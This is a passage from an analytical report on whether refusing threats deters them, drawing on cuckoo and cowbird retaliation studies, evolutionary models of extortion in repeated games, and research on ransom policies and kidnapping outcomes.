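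Later work on Spanish magpies fits the idea only partly. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* reports that magpies reject about 5% of natural cuckoo eggs, although cuckoos lay in 16% to 66% of nests depending on the year. It also reports that magpie chicks rarely survive to leave a nest with a cuckoo in it, because the cuckoo hatches earlier and grows faster. Magpies that comply by accepting the egg therefore save few of their own chicks. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* describes an experiment from 2007 to 2009 in which researchers replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie chicks and saw no sign that cuckoos retaliated.

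The most careful test involved brown-headed cowbirds and prothonotary warblers in Illinois. Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, put nest boxes on greased poles that ordinary predators could not climb. The warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers simulated refusal by removing the cowbird eggs on the day incubation began. To control whether cowbirds could get in, they used entrances either 44 mm wide, which admit both species, or 32 mm wide, which admit only the warblers.

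| Nests | Number | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds can return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg laid, cowbirds can enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds can return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, entrance then narrowed | 16 | 0% |
| Entrance too narrow for cowbirds throughout | 16 | 0% |

No nest failed where cowbirds couldn't get in, so another animal probably didn't cause the failures. The warblers stayed when the researchers removed cowbird eggs and then narrowed the entrance, so losing eggs wasn't enough to make them desert. Nests where the researchers removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they left it, so a warbler would do better to comply by keeping the egg.

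The 20% figure suggests another explanation, called farming. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it can destroy the eggs, wait for the host to lay again and then add its own. Farming alone should affect the first two groups in the table about equally, because the nests in both contained only warbler eggs. The much higher rate in the first group suggests that the cowbirds also retaliated. But a cowbird that had laid in a nest already knew where it was, and may have destroyed it only to get another chance to lay. Cowbirds laid in 85% of the replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson could follow, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period.

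A cowbird that "farms" hosts, destroying a nest so that they lay again, gains from the destruction itself, whereas a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. If cowbirds destroy nests mainly to farm, they won't learn to stop from having an egg refused unless hosts also refuse the second egg.

Retaliation does not seem to be common to all cowbirds. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examines records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Juncos did better when the egg was removed. Only 5 of the 46 other nests produced any young juncos, so these hosts had little reason to comply by keeping the egg anyway.

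The junco data come from nests that researchers disturbed for other purposes, and no comparison group had a junco egg removed instead. Turner and colleagues also found six possible cowbird attacks on nests, and a video shows a female pecking chicks in a nest where no cowbird had laid, which looks like farming. The researchers suggest that retaliation may be a local habit, or one that only some cowbirds have. Cowbirds reached the site only in the 1960s, and the juncos had always accepted their eggs, so juncos may have refused too rarely to make retaliation worthwhile.

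### Hosts that give in after punishment

The critics' objection to Zahavi is much weaker if hosts can learn. Destroying a nest doesn't save the rejected egg, but it may lead the host to accept the next one. In *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014) modeled three types of host. Accepters raise any foreign egg, and rejecters throw out every one. Conditional accepters throw out the first egg but accept the second if the parasite has destroyed their nest.

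There are two types of parasite. After a refusal, non-retaliators move on to another host, so they resemble bluffers. Retaliators destroy the nest of any host that refuses and then lay again in its replacement nest, so they are blind committers that return to the same target. In the main example, a retaliator can lay only 18 eggs a season, compared with 20 for a non-retaliator, because retaliating takes effort.

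Each host lays five eggs. It loses one of its own young when a parasite visits, another if it raises the parasite's chick and another if it has to lay a second clutch. This table gives the number of young a host raises:

| Host | Parasite doesn't retaliate | Parasite retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepter | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional accepter | 4 | 2 |
| Rejecter | 4 | 0 |

The next one gives the number of a parasite's eggs that hosts raise in a season:

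| Parasite | All hosts are accepters | All are conditional accepters | All are rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't retaliate | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Retaliates | 18 | 9 | 0 |

When retaliators are rare, conditional accepters raise four young to the accepters' three, so they spread. Non-retaliators then lose most of their eggs, while retaliators still get every second egg raised, so retaliators spread too. Once retaliators are common, conditional accepters raise only two young because they nearly always lose a nest before giving in. Accepters still raise three and replace them. But with so many accepters, hardly any host needs punishing, and non-retaliators do better because they can lay 20 eggs instead of 18. Retaliators become rare again, and the cycle starts over.

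Rejecters have no part in this cycle. If every host were a rejecter, neither type of parasite would reproduce. A parasite with no other hosts would then die out, though the equations can't show this because they track each type's share rather than the number of birds. Cowbirds regularly use more than 100 host species, so they would survive complete refusal by one of them.

Universal rejection doesn't last in the model, because conditional accepters, which give in after punishment, do exactly as well as rejecters against non-retaliators and better against retaliators. Selection therefore favors conditional accepters as long as any retaliators remain, and their acceptance lets retaliators reproduce. All hosts would gain if everybody kept rejecting until the parasites were gone, but each host whose nest has just been destroyed does better by accepting the next egg.

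The shares at which the cycle would stand still are easy to calculate once rejecters have gone. Let y be the share of accepters, and let β_N and β_M be the number of eggs that a non-retaliator and a retaliator can lay. Only accepters raise a non-retaliator's eggs, so yβ_N of them succeed. A retaliator needs one egg for an accepter and two for a conditional accepter, or 2 − y eggs per host on average, and each host ends up raising one. So β_M/(2 − y) of its eggs succeed. The two types do equally well when

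y = 1 − √(1 − β_M/β_N)

If retaliators lay 75% as many eggs as non-retaliators, half of the hosts are accepters at this point. The share of retaliators depends on what hosts lose by raising a chick and by laying again. With both losses equal, as in the example, the results are:

| Retaliators' eggs as a share of non-retaliators' | Accepters among hosts | Retaliators among parasites |
|---|---|---|
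| 90% | 68% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 29% | 77% |

Reducing the number of eggs a retaliator can lay therefore increases the share of retaliators at the balance point. They visit fewer hosts, so hosts are less likely to meet one and more inclined to refuse the first egg, which makes retaliation more useful. Harsher punishment lowers the share of retaliators, because fewer of them are enough to keep hosts accepting. If a host loses two young instead of one by laying a second clutch, the share of retaliators in the first row drops from 59% to 42%.

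The population doesn't stay at this balance. If there are slightly more accepters than the formula gives, retaliators need fewer second eggs and can reach more hosts. Each host is then more likely to meet a retaliator, which further increases the advantage of accepting. The swings grow until each type in turn becomes very rare. Abou Chakra and colleagues expect that in a small population, one type of host and one type of parasite would probably die out by chance.

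In a more complicated version of the simulation, parasites could lay several eggs in a nest, return without retaliating, or retaliate without returning. The same cycle appeared. Nearly all retaliators returned to the host they had punished, while parasites that only returned or only retaliated stayed rare. Most parasites evolved to lay a single egg per nest, because a host that will tolerate three eggs will also tolerate one. A threatener who can easily find more targets has the same reason to keep each demand small.

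It is less clear how the cycle could begin. Hosts benefit from giving in after punishment only if some parasites already retaliate, and parasites benefit from retaliating only if some hosts already give in. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that hosts may have learned to change their behavior for another reason, such as defending nests against predators. In Ellingsen's model, flexible bargainers created a similar opening for greedy ones. The Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia* quotes Abou Chakra as saying the team had confirmed Zahavi's hypothesis, but a model can only show that such behavior could evolve.

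### Adding farmers

The follow-up paper *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) added "farmers", parasites that destroy nests only to make hosts lay again. It also added hosts that accept an egg after losing a nest for any reason. These hosts did worse than those that gave in only to retaliators, because giving in to a farmer brings no protection.

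Farmers that lay at least as many eggs as non-retaliators replace them in the cycle, and farmers that lay fewer disappear. Farmers don't lead hosts to accept eggs, because a farmer destroys the nest before the host has had an egg to reject. An earlier model had concluded that hosts should reject every egg even when some parasites retaliated. Abou Chakra and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that model's assumption that retaliators were no more likely than other parasites to return to the same host, which meant that a host gained little by giving in.

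In the follow-up, hosts also lose some of their young by refusing, since they have to recognize the foreign egg and remove it. Suppose that retaliators lay 75% as many eggs as farmers, and that a host loses one of its own young whenever it raises a foreign chick or replaces a nest. Retaliators then make up 67% of the parasites at the balance point if hosts lose nothing by refusing, and 40% if they lose half a chick. Once hosts lose more by refusing than by raising the foreign chick, they accept every egg, and retaliators vanish because they have nobody left to punish. Retaliators in this model need hosts that refuse at first and give in later.

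Something similar may happen inside the body. Restif (2013), in *An offer you cannot refuse*, modeled microbes that can become more harmful once the host's immune system attacks them. Microbes that are about to be cleared have less to gain from keeping the host alive, so retaliating benefits them directly. When an attack at least doubles the harm, selection favors hosts that never attack. The model has two stable outcomes rather than a cycle, one with a fairly quick immune response and another with no response and milder microbes. In the outcome with no response, hosts never trigger the retaliation, so selection no longer acts on that trait and it can drift.

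### Extortion in repeated games

Birds punish by destroying something, but a player in a repeated game can also punish by refusing to cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When they play many rounds, each can base its next move on the previous round.

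In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player fix the relation between both players' average payoffs. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied how a subset of these, called extortion strategies, would evolve. An extortioner makes sure that

own payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's payoff − 1)

where 1 is what both get by always defecting, and the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With χ = 2, the extortioner always gains twice as much from cooperation as its partner does.

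One strategy with χ = 2 works as follows. The extortioner never cooperates after its partner has defected. If both cooperated in the last round, it cooperates again with probability 7/9. If it defected while its partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 2/3. The average payoffs per round are then:

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
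| Half the time, at random | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always | 3.50 | 2.25 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then defects in a quarter of rounds. Two ordinary cooperators would get 3 points each per round. A partner who refuses to be exploited can limit the extortioner to 1 point per round, but then also gets only 1.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, refuses in this way. Over many rounds it gets the same average payoff as any opponent. An extortioner's gain must be twice its partner's, so the two payoffs can be equal only if neither player gains anything. A tit-for-tat player therefore gets 1 against an extortioner, while it gets 3 against another tit-for-tat player. Two extortioners also get 1 each, because each one's gain would have to be twice the other's.

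Extortion therefore becomes less profitable as it spreads. With the payoffs above, a population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators would settle at about 29% extortioners, with both types earning 2.79. Hilbe and colleagues point out that such a mixture can't keep out players who use tit-for-tat or other conditional strategies. In their simulations, extortioners were never the most common type and did well only in populations of about ten or fewer, where lowering a rival's payoff helps almost as much as raising your own. They sometimes helped cooperation start by drifting into a population of defectors and then being replaced by more cooperative players.

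Extortion is much more successful when extortioners and their partners belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

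The slower side wins because it doesn't change its strategy once its partners always cooperate. An extortioner could then get 5 a round by always defecting, but its partners would stop cooperating and both would be back to 1 a round. Hosts that evolve slowly keep extorting long enough for cooperating to remain the microbes' best reply. Threateners and targets are often separate populations too. Targets who learn from a single punishment adapt very fast, while a blind committer with a fixed disposition hardly adapts at all. In the threat model, too, fast adjustment by targets could turn a population heading for refusal into one that complied.

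Whether extortion survives also depends on how players learn. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) modeled players on networks who interacted only with their neighbors. When players copied more successful neighbors, extortioners always died out. When each player instead considered a randomly chosen strategy and tended to switch if it would do better against its current neighbors, extortioners could persist. The better reply to an extortioner is often to cooperate and take the smaller share, so players who choose strategies this way will often give in. Copying others can instead spread a policy of refusal that works well for a group.

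### Players who don't bend

A player can also resist extortion without refusing to cooperate altogether. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, studied strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it tries to extort. Their example, PSO Gambler, came out of a machine-learning search. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after it has defected against a cooperator. If its partner defected against it, it still cooperates 52% of the time, and after mutual defection it does so 12% of the time. Using the formulas of Chen and colleagues, the average payoffs are:

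| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner against an unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Extortioner against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extortion) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Extremely large | 4.33 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.00 |

An extortioner does best by demanding as much as possible from unconditional cooperators but nothing extra from PSO Gambler. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game also aims to make extra demands unprofitable. But resisting lowers PSO Gambler's own payoff. With χ = 2, it gets 1.50, whereas an unconditional cooperator would get 2.25. PSO Gambler can still spread because resisting lowers the extortioner's payoff by even more (1.51 compared with 0.75) and because PSO Gamblers get the full 3 from each other.

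Chen and colleagues placed 100 players on a grid, each playing against four neighbors. When a player died, its neighbors competed to fill the space, and those with higher payoffs were slightly more likely to succeed. Occasionally a newcomer picked a strategy at random. The table gives the long-run share of extortioners.

| Extortion factor χ | Only extortioners and unconditional cooperators | PSO Gamblers also present |
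|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extortion) | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 44% | 25% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 28% |

These figures make the effect look bigger than it is. If payoffs made no difference, adding any third strategy would bring the extortioners' share down from a half to a third, as the first row shows. PSO Gamblers lower it further, to between 23% and 28%. Payoffs had very little influence on who reproduced in these calculations, so all the strategies stayed fairly common. Chen and colleagues note that their method doesn't work when payoffs matter more, because the strategies can then coexist for so long that one rarely takes over.

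Unbending players therefore make extortion rarer in this setting but don't eliminate it. New extortioners keep appearing, and the unconditional cooperators they exploit make up about a third of the population. PSO Gamblers can't displace the cooperators directly, because the two types earn the same payoff when they play each other.

### Giving in after the first punishment

The threat model can show what conditional acceptance does to blind committers. Suppose that a blind committer or a bluffer makes the same demand of a target ten times. With the usual values, the totals are:

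| Target's policy | Target's loss to a blind committer | Blind committer's payoff | Bluffer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies from the start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gives in after the first punishment | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Targets who give in after one punishment make carrying out threats more profitable than bluffing. They reward only threateners who have already hurt them, so they select for punishers. Targets who comply from the start reward bluffers and blind committers equally, and targets who always refuse leave blind committers worse off than bluffers.

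They also make refusal look more widespread than it is. If every target gives in after the first punishment, every first demand fails, and someone who counted only first meetings would conclude that all targets were refusers. Yet blind committers do nearly as well as they would if nobody refused. If some targets give in after punishment and the rest never do, blind committers profit when more than 37% of targets give in. With two meetings instead of ten, the figure is 67%, because there are fewer meetings in which to recover the loss from the first refusal.

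A target that expects all ten demands would lose far more by holding out than by giving in. But if a blind committer leaves a target alone after three refusals, a target that always refuses loses only 1.8, less than if it complied from the start or gave in after the first punishment. Refusing then benefits the individual target, which it never does against a blind committer who comes only once. However, giving up after three refusals also reduces the blind committer's loss on each refuser from 1.0 to 0.3. It can then profit if just over 15% of targets give in after one punishment, even if the other 85% always refuse.

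## Have policies of refusing ransom reduced kidnapping?

The United States and Britain say they will not pay terrorists for hostages, while several other governments reportedly do pay. Comparing them tests whether refusal makes threats rarer among people, and shows what happens to the victims in the meantime. Kidnapping differs from the threat model in that the government, company or family deciding whether to comply is usually not the person the kidnapper threatens to hurt.

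The American policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that President Nixon publicly refused. Hours after hearing this, the kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian.

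The policy binds only the government, so American families and companies are allowed to pay. According to the political science website Good Authority, most ransoms come from families, employers and insurers. A kidnapper who only wants cash may therefore rarely be refused, even when he takes citizens of a country whose government never pays.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Eight of these ten are also in the EU group, so similar results for the last two groups are not independent evidence. The table uses figures from Jenkins to show how often kidnappers of each group's citizens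 won a concession from anyone.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyze counts of rare events, to estimate when the underlying rate of kidnapping changed. They estimated that kidnappers' past successes in winning concessions increased later kidnappings by 64% to 87% in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and by 26% to 57% over the whole period from 1978. Killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping.

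Brandt and colleagues interpret the 87% estimate for the United States and Britain as an increase in kidnappings that the two countries avoided by refusing ransom. Nobody observed these countries under the opposite policy, so the figure depends on the model being right.

Kidnappers can profit even when most of their demands are refused. In the threat model, blind commitment breaks even when the refusal share is v/(v + c), where v is the gain from a success and c is the loss from a failure. A kidnapper who succeeds in 10.7% of cases therefore breaks even if the gain is about eight times the loss. If he succeeds in 23.8% of cases, the gain need only be about three times the loss.

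A broader study by Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) points the same way. Across 1,448 hostage events in 125 countries, a 10% rise in the rate of negotiation went with about 7% more terrorist activity. They measured terrorism in general, not just kidnapping, so the increase could include bombings funded by ransoms. The later published version, *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), reports a nonlinear effect, so no single percentage applies at every level of concessions.

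Neither study can easily rule out a common cause of ransoms and kidnappings. If a group that wants money becomes active where many French people work, both ransoms and kidnappings of French citizens will rise, even if the early ransoms did not cause the later kidnappings. Jenkins notes that al Qaeda took many of its hostages after 2001 in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons.

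### Fewer kidnappings or different victims?

Even if concessions cause more kidnappings of a country's citizens, refusal may only move the danger to other people. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people a year, half from countries that refuse and half from countries that pay. If they learn to tell the two groups apart and take only people whose countries pay, they still take 100 people, but a comparison by nationality makes refusal look completely effective.

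Now suppose kidnappers can't tell nationalities apart, and that refusal makes a fifth of them give up. The rest take 40 people from each group instead of 50. Refusal has prevented 20 kidnappings, but the same comparison shows no effect, because refusal protects citizens of the countries that pay as much as citizens of the countries that refuse.

The rise in kidnappings of Europeans that Brandt and colleagues found could come from new kidnappers or from existing ones who used to take Americans. David Cohen, a US Treasury official, suggested the second explanation in 2012 when he said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar claim in *U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom* but calls the evidence largely anecdotal.

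Counts of hostages give this claim little support. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001. Of these, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British, and the counts show no clear link to governments' ransom policies. But they aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were living or traveling in dangerous places. If far more Americans than Italians were exposed, each American could have been less likely to be kidnapped. And as the example shows, a lack of difference between nationalities is evidence that kidnappers didn't switch to victims from other countries, but refusal could still have changed the total number of kidnappings.

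Kidnappers often can't choose their victims by nationality. Many seize whoever is within reach, and some criminal gangs sell their captives to terrorist groups, which then decide how to use them. These kidnappers don't consider whether a victim's government will pay before they act, so a government's known refusal can't protect its citizens from being captured by them.

Kidnappers can easily tell a diplomat from a businessman. In the early 1970s Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands, and urban guerrillas there switched from officials to company executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. One kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, as much as guerrillas in neighboring Uruguay got from about 30 bank robberies. This is the clearest evidence of kidnappers switching targets, and it suggests that refusal by one kind of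 target does little to reduce kidnapping while another kind keeps paying.

Brazil and Uruguay followed opposite policies in the same years. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, which suggests that concessions encourage larger demands. Uruguay refused to free 150 prisoners in 1970, so the guerrillas killed an American adviser. They kidnapped the British ambassador in January 1971, which shows that one costly refusal need not end the kidnappings. By the mid-1970s, kidnapping had declined in both countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments' often brutal suppression of the groups responsible.

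### What kidnappers know and believe

A policy of refusing ransom can deter only kidnappers who know about it, believe it and care about it. Jenkins examined a database of 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, kidnapped 18 of the victims and probably knew nothing of American policy. Unknown kidnappers took another 118. Most of these kidnappers seem to have been criminals after cash, who would not care whether a government or a family paid it.

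The same database shows no obvious fall in kidnappings of Americans after the United States announced its policy. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. The average was only eight cases a year, so a moderate deterrent effect would be hard to detect, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the policy.

A promise to refuse may also be hard to believe. Suppose a government loses 10 if a hostage dies and 6 if it pays. It wants kidnappers to think it will never pay, but once they have a hostage, paying leaves it 4 better off. Kidnappers who understand this will ignore the promise unless the government would also lose more than 4 in reputation by breaking it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Kidnappers there released some hostages and took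 others, which gave them more to trade. Such deals may help explain why the American concession rate was so high before 2001.

Secrecy also distorts the evidence. If a government pays and denies it, researchers may record a refusal, and any later kidnappings then make refusal look less effective than it is. Some terrorists have made the opposite mistake, assuming that a rescue or an escape was really a disguised deal. A government that truly refuses can therefore fail to get a reputation for refusing, even after hostages have died because of its policy.

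A government's stated policy may be a poor guide to what targets do, as in Nigeria. THISDAY's *Tinubu* (2026) reports that the president promised in July 2026 that Nigeria would not pay or negotiate with kidnappers. Shibayan's *Kidnappers in Nigeria collected more than $5 million in ransoms* (2026) reports that a research firm counted 7,825 people kidnapped in the year to June 2026, 66% more than the year before, and $5.8 million in ransoms. One former captive said his father sold the captive's house and borrowed money to pay about $1,500. allAfrica's *Nigerians Paid N7.8bn Ransom in 2025* (2026) reports that one Boko Haram faction collected 90% of the total from eight incidents, although officials had repeatedly denied that anyone paid to end mass abductions. These figures can't show whether refusal works in Nigeria, because so many targets there comply.

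### What happens to hostages whose side refuses

In March 2013 kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers who were traveling together, David Haines from Britain and Federico Motka from Italy. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage*, a 2015 report from the US military academy at West Point, reports that the same group held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014. Four months later, the Islamic State beheaded Haines. Because the kidnappers took both men, the difference in nationality could affect only what happened after capture.

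The same pattern holds in larger samples. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Of the four Americans whom the Islamic State took in Syria, three were murdered and the fourth also died in captivity, while 14 of 16 continental Europeans went free. The Combating Terrorism Center found that jihadists executed 47% of American hostages and 12% of other Western ones.

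Refusal may not explain the whole difference, because jihadists had particular reasons to hate the United States and Britain, which were at war with them. Two comparisons help to separate the effect of policy from that of hostility. Jihadists also regarded France as an enemy, but they released French hostages much more often. Groups that were not jihadist executed 15% of their American hostages, five times the rate for all other nationalities, according to the West Point report quoted in Ragazzi's *Kidnapped by Terrorists*. Some of those groups may have been hostile to the United States too. *Prisoners and Politics* (Loertscher and Milton, 2018), a study of more than 1,000 hostages, found that the hostage's occupation and the type of group also affected who lived.

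In 2010, France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that change. But the first of those twelve deaths followed a failed raid, and attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage 20% of the time, so the French figures don't separate the effect of refusing ransoms from the effect of attempting rescues.

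A rough calculation shows that whether refusal leaves fewer people dead or captive depends on the cause of these differences. Of every 100 Americans held by jihadists, about 75 did not go free, compared with 19 of every 100 Europeans. Suppose paying ransoms would increase kidnappings by 87%, the highest estimate of Brandt and colleagues, and give Americans the same chance of release as Europeans. Then 100 kidnappings would become 187, but about 36 people would be dead or still captive instead of 75. With the same increase in kidnappings, refusal would leave fewer people dead or captive if policy accounts for less than about 62% of the difference in release rates. The calculation leaves out what terrorists do with ransom money, a consideration that favors refusing, and how refusal affects the safety of people of other nationalities.

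In 2015, President Obama kept the American policy of not paying ransoms, but said the government would not prosecute families who paid, and created new offices to coordinate the recovery of hostages. Richards (2026), in *Bringing Americans Home*, counts 34 deaths of Americans in captivity between 2004 and 2014 and 16 in the 11 years since. But the captors have changed. Foreign governments held 66 of the 74 Americans who were in captivity at some point in 2025, and militant groups or unacknowledged captors held the other eight. The releases that year did not depend on refusal, since 15 of the 34 Americans who came home did so through prisoner exchanges.

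Richards found 14 new cases in 2025, down from 27 in 2024. The decline may not be real, because the first count for 2024 was only seven and grew as families came forward. The figures also leave out ordinary ransom kidnappings, so they can't show whether criminals have become less interested in kidnapping Americans.

### Killing for publicity

A kidnapper who kills a hostage gives up any chance of a ransom for that person but may benefit in other ways. The Islamic State advertised its executions to attract recruits and show its conviction. By September 2014, more than nine in ten Americans had heard about the beheadings. According to Jenkins, some terrorists make demands they know a government will reject so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

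Killing one hostage can also raise the ransoms for the others. A group that holds Americans and Europeans may execute an American to frighten European governments into paying quickly. Because the American government refuses to pay, the group gives up the least ransom by killing an American, and it profits from the ransoms for the Europeans. If every government refused, killing a hostage would no longer help the group collect ransoms for the others, but it would still bring publicity.

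Some kidnappers want publicity and make no demand, so refusing to pay can't deter them. Many of the kidnappings in Uruguay involved no demand, and the guerrillas used some of them to expose corruption. Such kidnappers fall outside this report's definition of a threatener, as do those who gain more from a killing than they lose by it.

Other kidnappers kill hostages with no clear benefit to themselves. The foreword to Jenkins's study describes Antonio Savasta, who led the Venice branch of Italy's Red Brigades, as a man who could plan a kidnapping but had no idea how to negotiate its end, so his default was to kill the hostage. In 1981 his group murdered the executive Giuseppe Taliercio after 47 days, despite desperate efforts to negotiate. Six months later it kidnapped an American general, James Dozier, whom Italian commandos rescued on the 42nd day. Savasta resembles a blind committer, except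 that it is unclear whether compliance would have saved his hostages.

### Italy's attempt to stop families from paying

A family can hardly be expected to let a relative die to make strangers safer. In March 1991 Italy tried to take the decision away from families with a law allowing the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and their close relatives. In principle, this gives kidnappers reason to believe that a family won't pay, because it can't get at its money.

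Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared in Italy, but most of the decline came before the asset-freeze law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 511 cases from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. After that there were very few. These totals cover the whole country, so they show that kidnappings fell and didn't just shift to other victims, but they don't show how much the law contributed. The Calabrian mafia, which was behind most of the kidnappings, had been moving into the cocaine trade, which was safer and paid better. Barbieri and Mete also give weight to political pressure and police conduct, and treat the asset freeze as only part of the explanation.

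The law didn't always stop payments either. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears, and collected five billion lire, half of what they had demanded (*Hostage freed*, The Independent). *Ransom Kidnapping* (Detotto, 2015) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how long captivity lasts and how many hostages die.

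Catching kidnappers seems to reduce kidnapping more than refusing ransom does. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but kidnappers there are very likely to go to prison, and Jenkins credits this with keeping the crime down. So a threat can be unprofitable even when nearly everyone gives in to it. But harsher punishment can endanger hostages. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after the penalty for kidnapping rose, because a kidnapper who already faced a long sentence had less to lose by killing. The death rate fell again once Italy also raised the penalty for murder.

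## How many threats are still carried out when everyone refuses?

Kidnapping records can't show what universal refusal would do, because families and companies kept paying even where governments refused. The threat model can at least show what would follow from its assumptions. The figures below are original calculations using the same invented values as before. A blind committer loses c = 0.1 by carrying out a threat, and the target loses h = 0.6, where 1 is a year of the target's income.

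### How blind committers disappear

Suppose every target refuses and every threatener is either a blind committer or an abstainer. Each target meets one threatener per unit of time. If b is the share of blind committers, the replicator equation becomes

db/dt = −cb(1 − b)

The share, b, falls from 20% to 1% in about 32 units of time and then keeps shrinking towards zero. Adding up b over the whole decline gives the average number of carried-out threats per target, −ln(1 − b₀)/c, where b₀ is the starting share. Starting from 20%, the average target suffers about 2.2 carried-out threats and loses about 16 months' income. The number depends a good deal on luck, with about 11% of targets suffering none and 38% suffering three or more.

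If all targets complied instead, they would lose less at first. But blind committers would multiply, and after about ten units of time the compliers' total losses would exceed those of the refusers. In the time refusal takes to cut the share of blind committers to 1%, each complier would lose 4.8, compared with 1.3 for each refuser.

Refusal does the most damage when it is common but not universal. In the next table, the share of targets who refuse is fixed, and 20% of threateners are again blind committers at the start. The figures are averages over all targets, including those who comply.

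| Refusal share | Time until 1% are blind | Carried-out threats per target | Total loss per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 46 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 80 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 321 | 15.6 | 10.7 |

When 70% of targets refuse, blind committers meet fewer refusers than when everyone does, but they last ten times as long because the other targets pay them. A campaign that stalls at 70% refusal could therefore lead to seven times as many carried-out threats as one that persuades everyone.

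### Why the threatener's loss matters so much

Population geneticists know this calculation in another form. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, explain how J. B. S. Haldane calculated the number of deaths needed for a beneficial gene to replace its rival. He counted only "selective deaths", the extra deaths among carriers of the inferior gene because they lack the better one, and he counted offspring that were never born as deaths too. In the simplest case, the total is about −ln(p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the better gene's starting share. The strength of selection hardly affects this total, because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but for fewer generations.

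Abstainers correspond to the better gene here. Over the whole decline, threateners lose 0.22 each on average, whatever the value of c, the amount a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. The number of carried-out threats is that fixed loss divided by c, so targets fare worse when c is small. If c were 0.01 instead of 0.1, threateners would carry out 22 threats per target instead of 2.2. If c were 1, they would carry out about one for every four or five targets.

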